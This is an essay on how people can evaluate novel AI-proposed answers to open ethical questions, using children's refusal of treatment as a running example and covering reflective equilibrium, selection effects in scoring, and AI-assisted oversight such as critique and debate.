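# Judging new answers to open ethical questions when AI proposes them and human checking is slow

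## What a new answer to an ethical question is, and how people check one

AI systems can write answers to ethical questions that people have debated for generations without settling, and they write them far faster than anyone can examine them. Judging these answers is a problem for both moral philosophy and AI safety. Engineers can test a program by running it, and mathematicians can use a computer to check a proof. Most answers in ethics have no comparable test, so people have to think them through, which is slow.

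Take one question. Doctors recommend a treatment for a child, and the child says no. When should that refusal count? People who know the medicine, the law and the philosophy disagree, and four of their answers are familiar:

1. The refusal never binds. Parents and doctors act in the child's best interest until she comes of age.
2. The refusal binds from a fixed age, sixteen for instance.
3. The refusal binds whenever this particular child understands the decision and its consequences, however old she is.
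4. The refusal counts on a sliding scale: the more dangerous it would be to honour it, the less weight it has.

Putting these four answers in order of quality is a ranking task. The judge, whether a crowd worker, an ethicist, a group of citizens or another AI system, compares a fixed set of answers. Proposing a fifth answer is a generation task, because the possible answers are unlimited.

In *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar?* (Hastings Bioethics Forum, 2026), the bioethicist Tod Chambers described giving an AI program the case of a patient who refuses a low-risk, high-benefit treatment. Within seconds, the program listed the conflicting principles and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was able to decide. Chambers was not much impressed, because the program had applied established methods to a problem he had posed. He wanted an idea that would surprise the field, and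 some sign that an AI system could notice when an accepted practice needs correcting.

A reader asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for its opinion of the essay and posted the reply as a comment. Claude criticized the practice of asking children to agree to treatment. It argued that doctors override a "no" whenever the stakes are high enough, so the child's answer matters only when it matches what they were going to do anyway. Claude proposed "standing-to-be-wrong", a formal entitlement to make increasingly consequential mistakes. Clinicians would assess a child's standing separately from the medical risk and then weigh the two openly. A nine-year-old might have high standing on whether to keep her feeding tube visible but low standing on anything statistically dangerous. If the doctors still overrode her, they would have to count the override as a loss and could no longer dismiss it by saying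 she couldn't really consent.

Claude acknowledged in its reply that the idea resembles two older ones: "dignity of risk" from disability ethics, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg's "right to an open future" for children. A recombination of this kind probably fails Chambers' standard for novelty, which he illustrates with the composer John Cage and the jazz musician Ornette Coleman. A lower standard is more useful to someone who has to judge the answer. Here, a new answer means a principle, verdict or argument that was not among the options already being considered. If a hospital committee is considering four policies and receives a fifth, it has to decide what to do with the fifth even if that policy draws on older ideas.

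Even this modest kind of newness takes some checking. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* describes a small test in which the post's author asked Claude, in three separate sessions, for new impossibility proofs in ethics, meaning proofs that a set of attractive principles cannot all hold together. All three passed a quick sanity check. The first was mildly interesting but fairly obvious, the second got its result entirely from one of its own definitions, and the third was a trivial special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. The proofs were easy to get, but seeing that the third added nothing required knowing Sen's theorem, although Claude spotted this too.

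The question about the child is an open ethical question, meaning a question about what is right or valuable on which informed people still disagree after long argument. Some philosophers think all the important ones will stay open permanently. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, holds that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia and that philosophy will never produce a body of agreed truths. A commenter replied that philosophers once argued over whether matter consists of atoms, and that the rejection of chattel slavery looks like an irreversible result in ethics. Another commenter warned that a moral consensus can flip quickly. The slavery example seems enough to show that open questions can close. But the warning is also fair, so "open" describes a question's status at a given date.

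### Reflective equilibrium, worked through

A crowd worker who reads all five answers and picks a favourite within a minute makes a fast judgment. A slow judgment comes after long thought, research or discussion, as when an ethics committee spends a year hearing from nurses, parents and adults who, as children, had their refusals overridden by doctors. The usual account of slow judgment is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. A person adjusts principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

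Suppose a paediatrician wants to work out his view of the child's refusal. He begins with judgments he already holds. He thinks a nine-year-old should get her way if she refuses cosmetic surgery on a scar, but not if she refuses antibiotics for meningitis. He also thinks it is good practice to ask for a child's agreement even when the doctors will go ahead without it. Rawls admitted only *considered* judgments, those a person makes when well informed, calm and without a stake in the outcome. This rules out a judgment the paediatrician makes at the end of a night shift while the parents are threatening to sue.

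Next he looks for a principle that accounts for these judgments. The sliding scale fits the first two, because refusing scar surgery is safe and refusing antibiotics could be fatal.

Then he tries the principle on a case he had not thought about. A sixteen-year-old has been through two rounds of chemotherapy and refuses a third that offers a small chance of cure. Her refusal will probably end in her death, so the sliding scale gives it almost no weight. The paediatrician is nevertheless convinced that she should have a real say. He has to revise either the principle or his judgment about the case, and there is no formula for choosing between them. He follows the rule in the encyclopedia.com article *Reflective Equilibrium* and goes by what seems most likely to be correct on due consideration. He trusts his judgment about the case more than the principle, so he gives up the sliding scale and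 tries standing-to-be-wrong. This lets him rate her standing as high, after all she has been through, and weigh it openly against the danger.

Revision can also mean keeping the principle and giving up a judgment. His third judgment was that asking the child is good practice even when the answer will change nothing. Claude's argument about assent now bothers him, and after some resistance he decides that asking in such cases is a pretence he had mistaken for a kindness. He concludes that doctors should ask when a "no" could change the plan, and otherwise tell the child plainly what is going to happen.

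The paediatrician's principle and judgments now fit together, but Rawls asks for more than this narrow equilibrium. To reach a *wide* one, the paediatrician must also consider the rival principles he might plausibly accept, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant background theories. These include theories from developmental psychology about how well children foresee the effects of a choice, and theories of personal identity, if the adult the child will become has some claim on what the child decides now. The philosopher Norman Daniels added a requirement, which Knight calls the independence constraint, that the background theories rest on something other than the judgments they are meant to support. If the paediatrician believes a theory of autonomy only because he wants the sixteen-year-old to have her say, the theory gives his judgment no extra support.

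Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish this, and Knight describes the pure form of the method as impossibly demanding. Arguments also lead to new principles, which lead to further arguments and variants. The paediatrician's list of rivals could never be complete, and an AI system that can add fifty entries in an afternoon makes it longer.

The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a more basic objection to treating equilibrium as proof. He argued that nobody has given a reason to take a person's confidence in a starting judgment as a sign that the judgment is credible, so a perfectly coherent set of beliefs may still be fiction. Rawls himself accepted that one person might reach different equilibria, depending on which judgments he starts from or how his reflection proceeds. A colleague who has spent her career working with teenagers whose eating disorders make them refuse food could follow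 the method just as carefully and settle on the best-interest answer.

T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's defenders, replies that reaching equilibrium was never meant to prove a view correct. He says that when two careful people reach different views, they should go back to where their reasoning diverged and ask which of them made the better decision there. This seems right, and it gives a checker a definite way to examine a new answer. The checker can look closely at the judgments the answer depends on and the ones people would have to give up to accept it, though Scanlon's reply doesn't establish when the checker has done enough.

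### What "correct" could mean

What the paediatrician hopes to have found depends on whether he believes in moral facts. Moral realists think an answer is correct when it matches a moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks, and they treat equilibrium as at most evidence of that fact. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist. Some of them still call an answer correct if people would accept it with full information and after careful reflection, while others don't call any answer correct. Rawls stayed out of the dispute and called his method "a kind of psychology". Both sides still need to check their answers. Realists cannot measure moral facts directly, and Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that some appeal to human judgment is all but unavoidable because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Anti-realists can be mistaken about what they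 would accept on reflection, and even someone who thinks no answer is correct has reason to avoid a policy that rests on bad medicine or contradicts itself. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, suggests in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research group Forethought, that AI systems would have an easier time if moral truth did depend on human attitudes, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. It may be verifiable in principle, but in practice nobody can put a hospital's staff and patients through ideal reflection and record the result.

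### Where the proposal came from

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of using AI for moral philosophy research to the machine-learning literature, and named it value clarification. The paper starts from the problem that AI systems pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as clicks in place of wellbeing. Maximising a proxy can expose its faults. So can new situations, which force people to face ethical questions they had left unsettled, such as how to distribute vaccines fairly or what to do if many people come to spend most of their time talking to bots. The paper proposes building a system able to "philosophize at an expert level". Researchers might begin by aiming for a high score in the philosophy olympiad, having models predict the influence of past philosophy papers, or extrapolating where people's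 reflective equilibrium would end up. Later systems would defend positions in dialogue and look for flaws in the goals people had written down for AI.

A year later, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) gave the area a plainer name, automated moral philosophy research, in the fifth post of their series on Pragmatic AI Safety. They rated it three out of three for importance and one out of three for tractability, and wrote of its neglect that "no one is working on this."

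Their main reason for wanting it was value lock-in. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe two ways this could happen. A powerful group could use AI to perpetuate its own values, or whole societies could get stuck in a bad arrangement that resists attempts to leave it. Some people hope that humanity will pause for a "long reflection" on its values once it has powerful AI. If it does not, whatever value systems exist at that point may spread into the far future, along with any moral catastrophe that people are now committing without noticing. Better moral ideas would therefore do most good if they arrived early. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a related argument for AI systems that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral argument. Such a system would be harder to lock into today's values, but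 it could also be swayed by a bad argument that it mistook for a good one.

Woodside and Hendrycks listed four objections without endorsing all of them. One is that automating moral philosophy is pointless because the field makes no progress or has nothing useful to tell anyone. The end of the argument over slavery is evidence of progress, though one can dispute how much of the credit belongs to philosophers. Another objection is that sufficiently intelligent systems will be good at philosophy without special effort. Woodside and Hendrycks doubted this because clever, educated people are not especially good at reasoning about fuzzy abstractions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is unclear, because better reasoning might make a system's beliefs more coherent without correcting its mistaken starting points. This is the same complaint Brandt made, applied to a machine instead of the paediatrician.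 Even if such systems did turn out to be good at philosophy, people would still need a way to find that out.

A third objection is that humanity can leave all this to the long reflection, which is reasonable if a long reflection happens. The last is that nobody will trust moral progress that comes from a machine. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has since given a milder version of this objection, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have little time, and knowing that an expert wrote a text is some evidence that it is worth reading. Editors have a practical reason to sympathise, since AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals, as Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*. A good method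 of checking could remove this last objection, but not the other three.

By late 2026, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros had a working prototype called Pensatura, which develops philosophical arguments, examines objections to them and keeps the results for later inquiries (Clay 2026, *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*). In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis himself. Within weeks of publication, the journal barred AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

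## Why a new answer is harder to judge than a list of given ones

A hospital committee can correctly rank the four familiar answers on a child's refusal even if all four are poor, because it only has to compare them with each other. It could add a fifth answer, such as Claude's standing-to-be-wrong, to the same ranking. But to decide whether to adopt that answer, the committee must compare it with answers nobody has written, perhaps by standards that are mistaken if the answer is right. There is also a statistical problem if an AI system wrote a thousand ideas and the committee sees only the one that scored highest.

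### There is no answer key

Ethics has no answer key for the four familiar answers either, so researchers instead ask people to choose among them, then score an AI system by how often it makes the same choice. This doesn't work for the fifth answer, because the people surveyed never saw it.

Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022) faced an early version of this problem in *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions*. They had a language model answer readers' letters to the New York Times column The Ethicist and compared its replies with those of the philosophers who write the column. The usual automatic scores measure how closely one text resembles another, so a sensible reply could score badly because it differed from the philosopher's. The researchers therefore relied mainly on human judges, asking them which reply covered several perspectives, which was more coherent and which gave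 sound reasoning, but not which was right.

Most later tests do assume a right answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the ethical competence of language models. All but one test the models' verdicts on cases, and 52 compare those verdicts with a reference, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell and his coauthors object that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A researcher who wants a single right answer has to pool their opinions, but different ways of pooling give different results, and the pooled opinion can contradict itself.

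For example, three committee members are considering whether a fourteen-year-old's refusal binds. Ana thinks the girl understands the decision and that a refusal binds whenever the child understands, so she thinks this one binds. Ben agrees that the girl understands, but he rejects the rule and thinks her refusal doesn't bind. Carla accepts the rule but thinks the girl doesn't understand, so she also thinks the refusal doesn't bind. Each member is consistent, but the committee holds, by two votes to one on each point, that the girl understands, that a refusal binds whenever the child understands, and that this refusal doesn't bind. An AI system would have to contradict itself to match the majority on all three points.

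LaCroix and Luccioni go further in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) and argue that an ethics benchmark is impossible. One of their examples is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should spare. A system that matches the players' choices has matched their opinions, which may be wrong. Calling its score a measure of ethics also assumes moral realism. Their argument seems right about opinion surveys. But anti-realists who define correctness by what people would accept on reflection still have a standard to measure answers against, although no survey of quick opinions will reveal it.

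Even a perfect answer key of verdicts would leave out the reasons for them. The philosopher Baumann argues that the main moral traditions can agree about which acts are right and still disagree about why. Similarly, standing-to-be-wrong and the rule that a child's refusal is binding when the child understands might give the same verdict on almost every patient in a hospital. Much of what Claude added was a reason, and a test that checked only verdicts would miss it.

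Snoswell and colleagues propose asking AI systems to be reasonable, as people ask of each other. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. The paper also recommends checking justifications step by step against the work of human experts, and checking whether the reasons a system gives actually produced its verdict. None of the 69 papers had done the second check. The paper also recommends that researchers stop giving models tidy cases in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, which it compares to doing 99% of the work for the model. This matters for new answers, which are often valuable because they bring in something nobody had picked out.

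Consistency is probably the most useful of these tests for a new answer, because it needs no answer key. A checker can replace the child's illness with an equally dangerous one and see whether the verdict changes. Testing whether an answer falls within the acceptable range is more problematic. In a slaveholding society in 1750, most respectable people would have placed a demand for immediate abolition outside that range. If "reasonable" doesn't mean "popular", someone has to decide which unpopular views have good reasons behind them, which was the original problem. The proposals are also meant for grading AI systems as a whole, and a generally reasonable system can still write a bad answer.

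### The better answers that nobody proposed

A committee might know only two of the familiar answers, that a child's refusal never binds or that it binds from age sixteen. After hearing every argument for and against both, it might confidently choose the age limit. It would not learn from comparing the two that it had missed a third option, which is to look at what the particular child understands.

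Philosophers of science call this the bad lot objection, which Bas van Fraassen raised against inferring that a theory is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The best theory under consideration is likely to be true only if the true theory is likely to be among those considered. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* connects this with the problem of unconceived alternatives, an argument from the history of science that there may be theories today's scientists have not thought of. Ethics has a similar history. The philosopher Pogge (2007), replying to a reader on AskPhilosophers, thought later generations would probably hold certain moral views for very good reasons that nobody yet knows.

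*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey 2024) defends choosing the best explanation, but only for someone who already has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which normally happens late in an inquiry. An AI system can help a committee reach this point by writing out the obvious answers, but it also makes many more answers easily available, some of which take little thought to produce. *The big picture in normative ethics* discusses simple recipes for building rivals to a wide variety of moral theories. One recipe turns a theory of duties into a theory about which outcomes are best by counting a broken promise as part of a bad outcome. A list of five hundred answers could consist largely of such rewrites and still lack the one that matters.

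### Answers that reject the question

The standard trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, allows exactly two choices, so anyone who proposes a third has misunderstood the exercise. In a hospital, a third option can be a legitimate answer. For example, the question of when a child's refusal of treatment should count assumes that there is only one decision to make. A new answer might be to treat the child for two weeks and then give her refusal full weight, since she would know by then what the treatment is like. This proposal would score zero on the criterion "Does the answer say whether this refusal binds?", even though it may be the best answer proposed.

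A new answer can also conflict with the standard used to judge it. Perhaps the committee scores policies by expected years of life, and the new answer includes the claim that a childhood of being overruled is a harm this measure leaves out. The committee can't score the answer by years of life without assuming that the claim is false, or by the answer's own standard without assuming that it is true. It has to compare the two standards, and its scoring sheet provides no way to do that.

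A judge can't rely on how strange a new answer sounds. *Philosophy can make the previously unthinkable thinkable* (2019), an essay on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, points out that philosophers often defend positions far outside the mainstream, which can widen the range of views people will consider. It also warns that racists and fundamentalists can use such arguments for their own ends. *Some meta-ethical positions* lists a more radical possibility, that ethical truths involve concepts nobody has formulated yet. People today would then resemble their distant ancestors, who had a dim notion of number but no concept of zero. Nobody has shown that this is true of ethics, but if it is, a correct answer might at first look like nonsense.

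### Intuitions about unfamiliar cases

People check ethical answers partly by how they feel about the results, and those feelings depend on experience. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, compares this to learning to fish. Someone who learned in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not at ice fishing in Manitoba. Good intuitions depend on a representative set of past cases and on feedback that reflects what the person values.

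Greene was replying to the philosopher Peter Railton, who has a higher opinion of moral intuition. Railton describes a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury, drops her usual detached manner and wins the case. Greene doesn't deny that intuition can work this well, but the lawyer had long courtroom experience to draw on. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of sick children may be just as good at telling when a nine-year-old's "no" is serious.

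An AI system might propose that children record instructions at age ten that doctors must follow when the children are fifteen. Nobody has seen how fifteen-year-olds fare under instructions they gave at ten. The nurse may feel uneasy about the proposal, but she can't tell whether her unease comes from what she knows about children or only from the idea being new.

Testing the proposal on familiar cases often fails to separate it from its rivals. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) describes the philosopher Edouard Machery's version of this difficulty. To distinguish theories that agree about everyday life, philosophers have to invent cases that separate features that normally occur together, and this makes people's judgments about the cases unreliable. Even the order in which people read the cases can change their verdicts. For unfamiliar problems, Greene instead proposes reasoning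 from an explicit goal and an understanding of which actions would achieve it. This is slower and requires people to agree on the goal, which they often don't.

### Consequences for other judgments

If the hospital accepts standing-to-be-wrong for children, it will soon have to work out how the idea applies to other patients. Does the standing of an adult with early dementia decline, and who decides how fast? Does a teenager's long experience of anorexia raise her standing, or does the illness lower it? If a child has standing to refuse chemotherapy, may she also insist on a round of it that her doctors consider futile? Answering these questions may take medical research or legal advice, and any answer could be a reason to reject the original idea.

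Conflicts can also stay hidden until several judgments are combined. Any two of the conclusions that Ana, Ben and Carla reached by majority vote are compatible, but all three together are not. So it isn't enough to check a new answer against a person's other judgments one by one. Twenty judgments have more than a million possible combinations, so in practice people try a few cases that look risky and wait for critics to find the rest. A judge can look up the standard objections to a familiar answer, such as a fixed age limit, because critics have had decades to find them, but a new answer has no such record.

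### The selection effect

The top-scoring answer in a large pool tends to be overrated, partly because it won on errors in its favour. A simple model shows by how much. Give every answer a true quality, and let its score be that quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A quality of 0 is average for the pool, and the judge is as likely to score an answer too low as too high.

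If an answer scored 3, that score is the sum of its quality and an error. Since the two have the same distribution, we expect them to contribute equally, so the expected quality is 1.5. The same reasoning works for any score, so expected quality is always half the score.

The scores vary more than quality does because the variances of independent quantities add. The scores therefore have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares methods for calculating these averages.) Multiplying either figure by 1.41 gives the average winning score, and the winner's true quality averages half of that.

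| Answers in the pool | Winner's score | Winner's expected quality | Quality of the best answer in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The overestimate is the other half of the score, so it roughly triples, from 0.73 to 2.29, as the pool grows from 4 answers to 1,000. The winner from the larger pool is still much better than the winner from the smaller one, and the judge's only mistake is treating its score as its true quality.

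*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the chosen project disappoints on average even if every estimate was unbiased. In the paper's simplest example (reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth zero, but the one that looks best seems to be worth 0.85. A 2007 correction to the paper confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. A thousand answers from one AI model may be variations on a few ideas and differ little in quality, so the one that looks best could disappoint more than if the answers varied widely.

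Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the simple model this halves every score, so the same answer still wins. The order can change when the judge is less reliable about some answers than about others. Suppose a familiar answer scores 2 and the judge's error on it has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a strange new answer scores 3 with an error of 1.5. The adjustment lowers the familiar answer's score to 1.6 and the new answer's to about 0.9, so the familiar answer wins. This holds back every strange answer, good or bad, until someone examines it more carefully. It also requires knowing how large the errors are, which is hard to find out without an answer key.

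### When more search stops helping

In the simple model, a bigger pool always gives a better winner, but this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 2 is about a fifth as likely as an error of 1, but an error of 4 is only 3% as likely as an error of 3. Huge errors are so rare that a very high score has to come partly from quality.

With another common distribution, the Laplace, an error one unit larger is about a quarter as likely, however large the error already is. Beyond a certain point, a higher score no longer indicates higher quality. If the model uses Laplace error instead of normal error, with the same standard deviation, the winner's expected quality levels off at about 1.41 however many answers the AI system writes.

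Heavy-tailed errors are worse. If the likelihood of an error falls with the cube of its size, an error of 101 is 97% as likely as an error of 100. An enormous score is then nearly as likely for an ordinary answer as for an excellent one, so it is almost no evidence of quality. In a large enough pool, the highest-scoring answer is typically an ordinary one with an extremely large error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that these three patterns hold whenever quality is bounded and independent of error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had proved similar results for the training of language models. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed, pushing the measure higher can even do harm.

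Judges could plausibly make errors of this kind in ethics. A judge who missed the trick definition in Claude's second impossibility proof could have mistaken an empty argument for a major discovery.

Gui and colleagues tested how often this happens in pools of 32 AI answers per question, using learned scoring models as judges in subjects where a computer can check the answers. Failures were rare, and all of them were in programming. In a separate test on maths problems, they gave one scoring model the answers without the questions. Its accuracy was highest when it chose among four answers and about six percentage points lower when it chose among 256. The drop mostly disappeared when they replaced the missing question with a placeholder, so the unusual format probably caused it. Kwa and colleagues looked at two scoring models and found no clear sign of heavy tails, though they think error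 and quality are probably not independent in practice. Neither group tested ethical arguments. Gui and colleagues also warn that scores which work well in a small pool may not work in a larger one, because the winners in a larger pool come from a smaller top fraction of answers.

Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they depend on quality. If the judge's errors are largest for the worst answers, the top scorer in a huge pool can be worse than an answer picked at random. Something similar can happen if judges reward an appealing trait such as neatness. Suppose the score is quality plus neatness, and the two have a correlation of −0.5 because honest answers to hard questions tend to need exceptions. If neatness varies as much as quality does, searching still helps. If its standard deviation is twice that of quality, the score carries no information about quality. At three times,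 larger searches select worse answers on average. The top-scoring answer of 4 has an expected quality 0.19 standard deviations below average, and the top-scoring answer of 1,000 is expected to be 0.61 below.

The general condition for harm is that the correlation between neatness and quality, times the standard deviation of neatness, is below −1 (with the standard deviation of quality set at 1). No correlation can be lower than −1, so a trait added in this way can do harm only if it varies more than quality does. This is a realistic worry with AI answers, because a language model can change an argument's tone far more easily than its soundness.

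### More judges

Averaging several judges works well against independent errors, such as one judge's bad mood or another's careless reading. If all the error in the simple model is of this kind, averaging 100 judges cuts the overestimate for the best of 1,000 answers from 2.29 to 0.03.

But judges also share biases. Everyone on a cancer ward may have learned to put survival first, and they will then all mark down the same answers. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, 100 judges reduce the overestimate only to 1.33, and a million judges only to 1.32. The committee can estimate the judges' independent errors from how far their scores disagree, but a bias they all have looks like agreement. Greene makes a related point about moral controversies between groups, where each group's training may simply reinforce its own side's intuitions. Adding judges from outside the ward helps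 if they have different biases, but it would not correct a bias that nearly everyone has.

### New answers that are easy to judge

Some new answers avoid most of these problems. A hospital's rules might say that a child who understands her treatment may refuse it, and also that no child may refuse treatment that would save her life. Someone then points to a fifteen-year-old who understands dialysis and refuses it. Anyone can see within a minute that the rules conflict, whatever moral theory they hold, though deciding which rule to give up may still take a year. Readers can check the contradiction directly instead of relying on a score, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system found the case on its first attempt or its thousandth.

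Other answers are easy to judge because they give every side what it wanted. Suppose a child refuses a course of injections because she is terrified of needles, and her doctors and parents argue about whether to overrule her. Then someone finds a tablet that works equally well and that she is happy to take. Nobody has to decide when a child's refusal is binding. The committee only has to confirm that the tablet works, that the child agrees and that nobody else loses out. The last check is the easiest to get wrong, because the people who lose out may not be part of the discussion. For example, if the tablet is scarce, another patient may need it more.

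These cases don't show that judging moral reasoning is generally easier than producing it. Answers that satisfy everyone are probably rare on questions that have stayed open for centuries, since people have had good reason to look for them. But searching through thousands of AI answers is a good way to find any they missed.

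## The view that people can recognise better moral reasoning than they can produce

Some philosophers think much good moral reasoning is easier to recognise than to produce. Most people can see a contradiction in a hospital's rules once someone points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. Similarly, Bentham's Bulldog says it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level.

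In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now. If she waited, she would have a different child and could give that child a better start in life. Most people think she should wait, but she doesn't harm the child she has, because that child would otherwise never exist. A reader can see within minutes that this case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody, though very few readers could have come up with the case themselves.

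If people can generally recognise better moral reasoning than they can produce, philosophers could grade AI systems that reason somewhat better than they do. Journal referees already grade reasoning, and they sometimes recommend papers whose conclusions they reject. The essay that Daily Nous reproduced treats acceptance by a leading journal as evidence that several experts thought the reasoning was good. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Carlsmith also wants AI developers to draw on the best human judges of philosophy, even to assess arguments no human could have written.

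### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog's guest post for Forethought turns this idea into a plan, the "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill and grade the AI systems that take them.
2. Developers modify the systems to earn better grades. If philosophers can recognise reasoning above their own level, this eventually produces systems somewhat better than most philosophers.
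3. Those systems grade the next generation, and developers use the grades to improve it.
4. That generation grades the one after it, and so on.

The plan stops working if the graders reach a level where they can no longer recognise reasoning better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen but would find it a bit surprising, because people seem to keep this ability in other fields. A commenter at Forethought asked why anyone should believe people have the ability at all. One reason for doubt is that today's readers come to Parfit after forty years of commentary by other philosophers, which a new AI argument lacks.

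A small version of the first step is under way in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, where a committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves is judging essays written mainly by AI systems. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January. The results will show which AI essays good philosophers admire, but not whether those philosophers can reliably grade work that is better than their own.

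### Grading the reasoning and not the conclusion

A philosopher who rewards AI systems for agreeing with her will get systems that repeat her views, including the mistaken ones. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants graders to score the quality of the reasoning and to stay as neutral as they can between theories. A bad enough conclusion still counts against a system, since a system that concludes the Earth is flat must have reasoned badly somewhere. This exception needs care in ethics, because a correct new answer may look just as absurd to graders.

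In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue that people can grade philosophical arguments more easily than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. Bob could object that it gives the wrong verdict in some trolley cases, or that it breaks down when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection is more central, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute but nearly irrelevant if Alice was only talking about finite cases.

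The researchers collected critiques of this kind and graded each from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claim under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes that claim. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes a quarter of it. Saying that most philosophers reject a view adds nothing to a critique's strength score.

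To find out how well graders agree, four people independently graded the same 52 critiques, and two others graded some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They could change a grade for reasons related to the argument, but not merely because others disagreed. This reduced almost all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, graders who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

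One of the three large disagreements that remained was over the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall grades ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling each grader found the comparison.

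The graders also had trouble deciding which replies a critique should anticipate. One position in the dataset holds that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Parfit's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child is a known objection to that view, because her choice seems wrong even though waiting would have produced a different child. The graders didn't always agree on how much such replies should lower the score.

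This is encouraging evidence that people can separate reasoning from conclusions, though all four main graders were authors of the paper and may think alike. Two law graduates did much worse in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where they read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90. But they were predicting persuasion, which is different from grading soundness.

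### How AI could help a human judge

Scalable oversight means using AI help so that people can judge work they could not judge alone. Take the argument about assent that won over the paediatrician. An AI system could break it into parts:

1. Doctors override a child's refusal when the stakes are high.
2. Asking "Do you agree?" implies that the child's answer will count.
3. So when the stakes are high, the question misleads her.
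4. Doctors should not mislead children.
5. So when the stakes are high, they should not ask.

A nurse can confirm the first step from experience, and most people will accept the fourth. The third and fifth follow from the others, so the judge can concentrate on the second.

Next, an AI critic looks for flaws. It might point out that doctors also ask to learn things. A nine-year-old who refuses an injection may turn out to be afraid of being held down, so she could sit on her father's lap instead. She still gets the injection, but asking her did some good. The judge might never have thought of this, but can easily check it with a children's nurse.

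In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of the judge. The system defending the argument could reply that a doctor can learn all this by asking "What worries you?", without promising the child anything. Its opponent could answer that doctors would then still be consulting the child, only in different words. The judge now has a much smaller question to settle, whether "Do you agree?" misleads a nine-year-old, and researchers could test that by asking some nine-year-olds.

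Other arguments can't be reduced so easily. If people disagree about whether a small chance of survival outweighs a girl's wish to stop chemotherapy, breaking the argument into parts shows where they disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement. An AI system can also write an argument with so many steps that the judge suspects a mistake but can't find it. Cooper and colleagues grade clarity partly for this reason.

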